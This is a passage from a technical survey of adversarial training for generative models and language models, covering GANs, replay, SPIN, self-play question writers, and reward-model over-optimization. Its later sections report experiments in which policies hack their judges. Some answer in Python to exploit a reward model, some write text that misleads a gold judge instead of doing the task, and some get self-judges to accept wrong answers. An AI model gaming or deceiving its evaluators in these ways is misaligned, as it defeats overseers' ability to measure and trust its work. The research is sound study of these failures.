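
Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel and leave

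$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, a full lap around the equilibrium takes 63 steps, and the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps. With half the step size and twice as many steps, the distance still grows by 28%.

If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays exactly constant, and the players go round an ellipse forever. GAN training usually alternates, so this version is the closer model.

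The same game arises with text. Suppose a generator can write only sentence A or sentence B. A's share of its output exceeds A's share of real text by x, and the discriminator scores B above A by y. The discriminator's average score is then xy higher on real text than on generated text. The generator writes A less often as long as B scores higher. B still scores higher when A's share matches real text, so the generator goes on to write A too rarely.

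### Which penalties stop the circling

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied the Dirac-GAN, whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its output at θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as ψx, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With a linear loss, this is the xy game in θ and ψ. With the usual logarithmic loss, they proved that simultaneous steps still move away from the equilibrium at every step size. In their experiments, alternating steps circled it.

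The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. The loss gives the discriminator no incentive to flatten out once the generator is right. Wasserstein GANs have the same problem if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't help either, since it pushes the slope toward 1 even at the equilibrium, although Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that it works well in practice.

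The penalties that restore convergence push the slope towards zero:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

The R₁ penalty applies to real examples and the R₂ penalty to generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN both equal γψ²/2, which acts like friction on the discriminator. With a linear loss, γ = 1 and step size h = 0.1, about 1% of the original distance from the equilibrium remains after 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, under some regularity assumptions, more general GANs trained with either penalty converge to the equilibrium if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps.

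The theorem doesn't cover training that starts far away, as real training does. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, ran into this gap while building R3GAN, an image GAN without the usual collection of tricks. Their loss compares each generated example with a real one, as the discriminator's loss in generative adversarial distillation does. They proved that either penalty makes this loss locally convergent too, then tested it on the same 1,000 combinations of digits as in the unrolling experiments:

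| Loss | Penalty | Combinations produced | KL divergence from the even spread in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | R₁ | Diverged | – |
| Paired | R₁ | Diverged | – |
| Ordinary GAN | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With R₁ alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so smoothing the discriminator around real images does little to smooth it around generated ones. The third row also shows that a GAN can train stably and still miss almost a third of the modes.

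R3GAN reached a Fréchet distance of 2.75 (lower is better) on 256-pixel photographs of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a standard image GAN. Most of the improvement came from the network design. In shorter runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its tricks raised that to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern layers then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made the modern layers usable because it is stable. They hadn't yet tried the method on large text-to-image tasks.

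R₁ and R₂ limit how steeply the discriminator's score changes with its input, but policy gradients never use that slope. In the game with sentences A and B, the equivalent is a penalty on the size of the score difference y. The logarithmic loss already has some of this effect when real and generated text overlap, because it penalizes a discriminator for being confident about a sentence that both sources produce equally often.

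### Forgetting and replay

The standard GAN algorithm shows the discriminator each batch of fakes once and then discards it, even though an image that the generator made at step 100 is still a fake at step 10,000. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) reported that its generator, which made synthetic images (including images of eyes) look more realistic, could bring back artifacts that the discriminator had forgotten. The paper's remedy, now called replay, was to keep a buffer of past fakes. Half of the fakes in each discriminator batch came from the buffer and half from the current generator, and new fakes then overwrote a random part of the buffer.

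*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes the cycling to catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old abilities as they learn from new data. Once the discriminator can no longer recognize an old kind of fake, the generator can fool it by making that kind again, and the two can oscillate. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tested replay on the Dirac-GAN and found that keeping a single old fake in the discriminator's data brought training close to the equilibrium. It also notes that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so a replay buffer can cover only a little of what a large generator has produced. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) stores no images and instead gives the discriminator an extra task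 based on rotated images, so that it retains useful features.

Replay stops the discriminator from estimating the current ratio p/q. Suppose that A and B are equally common in the data and that the generator, which used to write A 80% of the time, now writes it 50% of the time. If half the fakes are old, A makes up 65% of all the fakes, and the best discriminator scores A at 0.43 and B at 0.59. It therefore keeps pushing the generator away from A even though the generator now matches the data. Using a smaller share of old samples reduces this effect.

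Scialom and colleagues used a very small share in ColdGANs, where old samples replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples. They had tested discriminators on summaries from the same generator one epoch earlier:

| Discriminator's training samples | Probability of "human" for current summaries | For summaries from one epoch earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

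Both discriminators judged the older summaries less accurately, though they still scored them far below the 0.79 they gave human text. But these discriminators had trained only on the final generator's output, so the test shows that the ability to detect current samples doesn't fully carry over to older ones. It doesn't measure whether a discriminator forgets how to detect samples it once could.

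Replay has since returned with larger language models, for example in the buffer of earlier answers that RARO's critic needs.

### SPIN: a model against its previous version

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method, SPIN, in which the opponent is the model from the previous round. It needs only prompts x with reference answers y:

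1. The current model p_t writes its own answer y′ to each prompt.
2. A copy of the model, p_θ, trains to distinguish the reference answers from the model's.
3. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the process repeats.

The copy doesn't output a verdict. To see how it can act as a discriminator, start with a separate discriminator f that scores answers. The best generator against f, with a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from p_t, is proportional to p_t e^{f/λ}. Solving for f gives λ log(p_θ/p_t), up to a constant. If f has this form, whoever trains the discriminator gets the next generator for free. The loss is

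$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$$

This is the DPO loss with the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues proved that a model that already matches the data can't lower this loss any further, so the data distribution is a fixed point. They also derived where a round would end if it reached its exact optimum:

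$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Whether repeated rounds approach the data depends on λ. Suppose that the data contain answers A and B equally often and that the model starts by writing A 60% of the time:

| λ | Share of A after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 54% |
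| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | over 99.99% |

Each round multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 0.5 the model alternates forever between two wrong answers, and at smaller λ the swings grow. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the first three rounds and λ = 5 for the fourth. Their results showed no such swings, probably because each round used a very small learning rate and stopped after two epochs, long before reaching the optimum.

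The experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from that collection. From the second round on, the training data combined the new answers with those from the previous round, which is a form of replay.

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K (math) | TruthfulQA | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
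| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |

For comparison, the same starting model scored 61.31 after DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. Training for more than two epochs in the first round added little and never reached the second round's score, so new answers from an updated opponent mattered.

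Chen and colleagues interpret the small gain in the last round as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had cut the peak learning rate by 80% one round earlier and raised λ fiftyfold for the last round, and either change would shrink the gain. The theory does imply a limit, as they acknowledge, because SPIN can at best match its data. They call those data human, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so in the experiments SPIN was moving one language model towards the output of others.

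Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, object that SPIN treats everything the model writes as inferior because it is not from the dataset. If a model solves a math problem correctly but words its solution differently from the reference, SPIN lowers the probability of that solution. The objection is serious when each prompt has only one reference answer, because the data then don't show that other wordings are acceptable.

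Wu and colleagues train one model both to generate examples and to judge whether examples are real or fake, alternating between the two. They report better results than SPIN's on math, science questions and programming. However, their theory also puts the equilibrium at the data distribution, so the model would eventually stop producing correct solutions that never appear in the data.

### Each round begins with maximum likelihood

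At the start of a SPIN round, p_θ equals p_t, so both log-ratios are zero and the slope of ℓ is −1/2. The first step therefore follows

$$-\nabla L = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, because a model's log-probability gradient always averages to zero over its own samples. What remains is λ/2 times the maximum likelihood gradient, or a twentieth of it at λ = 0.1. On average, the rejected answers contribute nothing to this step except noise. (In later rounds of the experiments this holds only for the new answers, since the replayed ones came from an older model.)

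Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, found the same identity ten years earlier. The paper studies noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model p_m to distinguish data from samples of a fixed noise distribution p_g, using p_m/(p_m + p_g) as the discriminator's score. The method works badly if the noise is too easy to recognize, so Goodfellow considered the hardest possible noise, a fresh copy of the model after every step. He called this self-contrastive estimation and proved that its expected gradient is half the maximum likelihood gradient. SPIN's first step also gives half the maximum likelihood gradient at λ = 1.

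SPIN would therefore be maximum likelihood training with a different learning rate if it updated its opponent after every step. It differs only because it keeps the same opponent for a whole round (about 1,560 steps in the first). After the first step, p_θ has moved away from p_t, so the second average is no longer zero and the loss starts to lower the probability of the opponent's answers. Any advantage over further fine-tuning has to come from these later steps. The benchmark results suggest an advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the extra epoch of fine-tuning used the full set of 200,000 dialogues.

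*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* distinguishes noise-contrastive estimation, where the discriminator contains the model of the data, from GANs, where the generator does. By this test, SPIN is closer to noise-contrastive estimation, though it resembles a GAN. Within a round, SPIN minimizes a fixed loss against a fixed opponent, so it can't circle as the players in the xy game do and can only overshoot from one round to the next.

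### Question writers that repeat themselves

In other self-play systems, both sides train on each other's output and there is no reference data. R-Zero has a Challenger that writes math questions and a Solver that answers them, both starting from the same base model. The Solver answers each question several times, and s is the fraction of those answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when half the answers agree on the most common one, minus a penalty if the question shares too many word sequences with others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on these questions, using its own most common answer to each as the label.

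*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's average on seven math tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the base model's 42.6. When GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it classified as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even though the falling batch penalty suggested that the questions were getting more varied. The paper attributes this to the penalty leaving out earlier rounds and comparing only wording, so two puzzles that require the same algebra can count as different if one is about chickens and rabbits and the other is about cars and motorcycles.

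Their system, R-Diverse, adds three things to R-Zero:

- **A memory of past questions.** The Challenger pays a penalty if a new question is too close to any single stored question or to the stored questions on average. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.35 would cost it 0.25, half of the largest reward it can earn.
- **A comparison of methods.** A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and the system measures similarity between programs.
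- **Replay.** Questions from earlier rounds make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

With these changes, the duplicate share fell from 59% to 53%, and the math average rose in every round:

| Version of R-Diverse, 4-billion-parameter model | Math average after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.6 |
| No replay | 51.2 |
| No comparison of methods | 50.5 |
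| No memory penalty (replay kept) | 49.9 |

The evidence for the memory penalty is fairly good, but the effect of replay could be chance. Between the third and fourth rounds, the full system's score on one of the seven tests rose from 6.3 to 16.0, enough to move the average by the same 1.4 points. R-Zero's decline was milder with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose score peaked at 54.7 and ended at 53.1, still above its base model's 49.2.

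The absolute duplicate shares are high by design, because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two questions that use the same technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of earlier questions also grows every round, which makes a match more likely. That could explain part of the rise in R-Zero's share, but it makes the fall in R-Diverse's more impressive.

### Returning to old questions or never leaving them

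Li and colleagues call R-Zero's repetition "mode cycling", but their measurements don't establish a cycle. A Challenger would produce many duplicates if it wrote about divisors, then sequences, then divisors again, but also if it wrote about divisors in every round. R-Zero's Challenger had low entropy throughout, which fits constant repetition at least as well as cycling. Comparing each round's questions with those from each earlier round separately would help to distinguish the two, since a cycling Challenger's questions should resemble those from some older rounds more than those from the round just before.

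The GAN explanation would also require the Solver to forget. Once the Solver had mastered a kind of question, s would approach 1 and the Challenger's reward for asking it would fall to near zero. If the Solver later forgot, the Challenger could gain reward by returning to that kind of question. Li and colleagues don't report whether R-Zero's Solver forgets. In R-Diverse, the Solver's accuracy on first-round questions rose from 55% after one round to only 60.5% after five. If its answers are about as consistent as they are accurate, those questions still give the Challenger a reward of around 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. A Challenger can therefore keep repeating itself even if the Solver forgets nothing, because the Solver learns too slowly.

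The more secure lesson from GANs is that a memory of earlier rounds can prevent repetition across rounds, which a penalty limited to the current batch can't do. PacGAN's discriminator has the same limitation as the penalty, since it detects repetition only among the samples it receives together.

Circling also requires players with opposed interests. A judge that retrains on its own judgments of the generator's output doesn't oppose the generator, and Sarr (2026) found a different failure in that case in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*. His generator wrote sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so he could calculate the true quality of all 4,096 possible outputs. When the generator and judge trained together, quality rose once and then stalled. The judge's scores kept rising while their correlation with true quality fell, and the generator became almost deterministic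 and got stuck instead of circling.

| Judge | Final true quality | Correlation between judge and true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |

The best schedule in Sarr's experiment is the reverse of the one for Wasserstein GANs, whose critics take five steps for every generator step. Extra updates help a critic with true labels keep up with the generator, but Sarr's judge had no true labels, so frequent updates mostly gave it more chances to drift. The experiment is far too small to settle what happens with real language models.

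## How a generator learns to exploit its referee

In Sarr's experiment, the judge's scores kept rising after true quality had stalled. This is reward hacking, and it requires no cleverness or intent from the generator, because training raises the probability of any output that scores well, including those the judge overrates by mistake.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes a GAN's generator as trained to fool its referee, the discriminator, so succeeding at this is not a malfunction. The generator's loss contains no other measure of quality. GANs can still produce good images because the discriminator keeps learning.

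### Why a GAN can tolerate it

Suppose 30% of real news sentences contain a date, but only 10% of the generator's do. Dates are then three times as common in real sentences, so a discriminator that used only this feature would score a sentence with a date at 0.75. The generator then learns to put dates in 90% of its sentences.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm, the discriminator trains on new fakes before every generator step, and every fake is labeled "generated" even if it fooled the previous discriminator. Dates are now three times as common in generated sentences as in real ones, so the discriminator's score for a date falls to 0.25. The generator now gains by writing fewer dates, and this incentive disappears only when it uses dates as often as real writers do.

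If the discriminator were frozen, a date would keep scoring 0.75, and the generator would eventually put one in every sentence. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student model exploited answer length in a similar way after about 300 steps against a frozen discriminator.

### Reward-model over-optimization

A reward model fitted once to human comparisons is also a frozen referee. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can safely train against one. Having people grade outputs throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to fit smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy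 and recorded the scores it received from both reward models.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first applies to best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The second applies to reinforcement learning. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset them.

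For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers improves the gold score by 1.0, the largest gain possible with this proxy. Choosing the best of 22,000 improves it by only 0.75, about the same as choosing the best of six. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to become less reliable as the answers become less like those it was fitted on. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy's. A proxy might learn to score longer answers higher, which could be right for all the answers in its training data but wrong for the much longer ones that the policy learns to write. Gao and colleagues attribute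 most of the fall to errors of this kind.

Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, although proxies fitted on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

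More labels allow more optimization, but not much more. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proved a limit on the true gain Δ for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because the labels cover only some of the relevant answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

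Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the divergence K grow in line with log(pM). Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons, M, justifies only 0.69 nats more divergence. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score fitted √log M (R² = 0.992) much better than √M (0.803). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

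### Self-play on school math

A reward model at least starts from labels that someone else supplied. In self-play, the judge may have only its own opinion of an answer. Zhou tested what happens then, using Qwen3 4B (an open model from Alibaba) and the school math problems in GSM8K:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the correct one.
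3. DPO trains the model on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question.
4. The process repeats once with the new model.

A separate program checked the final answers against the dataset's solutions, but its results weren't used in training. On the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202.

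The accuracy was so low because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning by switching off its usual thinking mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed one minus accuracy. Training came surprisingly close to that limit, with a gap of 0.735 out of a possible 0.791.

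When the models reasoned normally, they started with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.88, and the gap was 0.086 to 0.125, roughly six to nine times smaller, mainly because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play in the one such run for which Zhou reports the figure.

The gap of 0.735 therefore comes from a stress test and isn't an estimate for ordinary training on school math. It is more relevant to problems at the limit of a model's ability, where accuracy is low even with reasoning. Some self-play systems, such as R-Zero, target such problems.

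Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the correct one and changed nothing else. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

### Why more judges didn't help

The model might simply have learned the quirks of one judge. To check this, Zhou gave its wrong answers to other judges, which had played no part in training. The table shows the share they accepted, in one of the three runs:

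| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the judge used in training) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play, although Llama was much less affected than the others. Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the 14B model, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

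A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they are all more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Answer length doesn't explain the effect, because the wrong answers accepted after self-play were shorter on average than those accepted before.

### Making the judge answer first

What did help was making the judge solve the problem. These are the shares of wrong answers that the Qwen3 4B judge accepted after self-play:

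| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Grades the answer | 0.89 |
| Grades it, with instructions to solve the problem and reject if uncertain | 0.719 |
| Writes down its own answer first, then compares | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer, then compares | 0.010 |

The first three figures come from a subset of 128 questions and the last from the full test set. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge to it, and that having the judge commit to its own answer first breaks the anchoring. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

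Part of the improvement may come from more reasoning. As a blind solver, Qwen3 4B got 93% of the problems right, but about 21% with its reasoning suppressed, so it must have been working the problems out. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict. To separate the two explanations, one could give the ordinary judge as much room to reason as the blind solver and see whether it still accepted more wrong answers.

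The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, without any training, by having a judge pick the best of 16 programs. He then measured the gap between how often the judge accepted the chosen programs and how often they passed unit tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

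When Zhou used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward on school math, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the better judge prevented reward hacking without improving the model's math.

A model doesn't always learn to exploit even the ordinary judge. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

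### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold standard

Many useful tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, have no single answer for a judge to compare responses against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge referees such tasks better when it reasons about a response's quality before scoring it. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI that served as the gold standard. They then used the smaller judges to train policies and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate those policies at intervals.

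Every policy that trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this. Policies that trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
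| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falling |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falling |
| 4B, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rising |
| 8B, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rising |

The agreement figures, measured on a fixed test set where 100 is perfect agreement, don't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the gold score rose with the judge that had the lowest.

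However, the rising gold scores also came from reward hacking. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B policy and found that in all of them it had stopped doing the task and was writing text that misled the judge about whether the response was appropriate. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about this pattern, but the judge still gave high scores.

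The same kind of output also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from two other models scored lower.

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down if policies could manipulate the referee, but they thought their own models were too weak to do so. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a fairly small policy manipulated a much larger gold judge. The gold score then stopped being a useful measure of quality, and only reading the outputs revealed the problem. Text that misled the small judges probably tended to mislead the gold judge too, because they had learned to reproduce its reasoning.

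### The most accurate judge isn't always the best trainer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in story writing, but there the non-reasoning judges usually did better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, then trained smaller judges to match its verdicts. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. These judges then compared pairs of new stories from a policy, which was trained on their choices with DPO.

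The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with non-reasoning judges.

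Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge would train a policy, even among versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. The accuracy test used human stories, while the policy's stories changed throughout training, so a judge could get better at judging human stories and worse at judging the policy's.

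Using a larger judge helped more reliably. When the policy had 4 billion parameters, replacing a 4-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

Raychev and colleagues may disagree with Liu and colleagues about reasoning less than it seems. In both studies, gold scores fell when reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, which is the only way Raychev and colleagues trained theirs. The judges that led to the highest gold scores in each study had learned to work most like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' best judges copied the gold judge's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' best judges gave verdicts without reasoning, as their gold judge did. A policy could get a high gold score by exploiting errors that its training judge shared with the gold judge.

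Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, and their other checks don't rule it out. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge had the same opening line, despite their high ratings. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The evidence that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't identify the best judge for training is therefore stronger than the evidence that either kind of judge is better.

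### When the questions exploit the referee too

Self-play with a Challenger adds another way to exploit a referee, because the Challenger gains when the referee gives a low score. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B play both Challenger and Solver. A frozen reward model scored the answers, and the Solver was rewarded for high scores and the Challenger for low ones.

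The Challenger can lower the score by writing a difficult instruction, which is the purpose of the game, or by writing a meaningless one that nobody could answer well. Kuba and colleagues used a KL penalty to discourage meaningless instructions, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into what they called "adversarial nonsense". The Solver also learned to exploit one reward model by answering most instructions in Python code, even when code was clearly unhelpful.

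The remedy was to have a frozen copy of the original model grade each exchange from 0 to 7 for the clarity of the instruction and the usefulness of the answer, and to add this grade to both players' usual rewards. Suppose that a hard but clear instruction leads to a reward-model score of −1 and a quality grade of 6, while a meaningless one leads to −2 and 1. Without the grade, the Challenger earns more for the meaningless instruction (2 versus 1), but with the grade it earns more for the hard one (7 versus 3).

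Kuba and colleagues report that play could then continue "effectively, indefinitely". These are the resulting models' win rates against the original model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties possible:

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from a model already trained on human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on prompts from a dataset | 40.9% | – |
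| Self-play without the quality grade | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality grade | 40.6% | 43.1% |

In the second column, the starting model is the one that won 40.9%. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The results support the claim that self-play can do about as well as training on a dataset of prompts, but they are only weak evidence that the quality grade improves the final model. The grade's main demonstrated benefit is that it prevents degenerate play.

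With the reward model that favored Python, rising rewards didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results for any of the training methods, so Kuba and colleagues switched to a newer reward model for the final experiments. They acknowledge that the reward model's judgment limits how good the Solver can become. The quality grade doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from another frozen referee, which the players could also learn to exploit.

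### What retraining the referee can repair

Retraining works best on errors that come from unfamiliar outputs. Once the policy starts writing very long answers, new labels that mark many of them as bad can correct the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this over four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model labeled the newest policy's answers, and the researchers fitted a new proxy reward model. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

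Fitting each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as fitting it on only the newest labels. Old labels help because they stop an old trick from working again, as replay does in a GAN. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar change to generative adversarial distillation. It points out that the discriminator's reward depends on which of the student's answers it trains against, and it adds comparisons that persist across updates, while the student still learns from fresh answers.

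Improving the referee doesn't automatically repair the generator. In the four-round experiment, policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, likely in part because they had lost diversity. If a policy has almost stopped writing short answers, for example, a corrected reward model has few short answers to reward. Restarting from the original policy avoids this loss of diversity.

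Retraining also leaves ordinary noise in place. In Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining offsets the loss described by β but doesn't change α, which includes the part of each gain that comes from random errors in the reward model's scores.

Most importantly, the new labels have to mark the exploit as bad. A GAN's labels always do, but a language model's may not. If Llama 3.1 8B relabeled the wrong answers from Zhou's experiment, it would mark 57% of them as correct, and a judge retrained on those labels would learn to accept them. Using gpt-oss-120b to relabel the misleading outputs that Liu and colleagues found would be worse, because it gives them high scores and each round of retraining would teach the smaller judge to do the same.

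## Where the referee's labels come from

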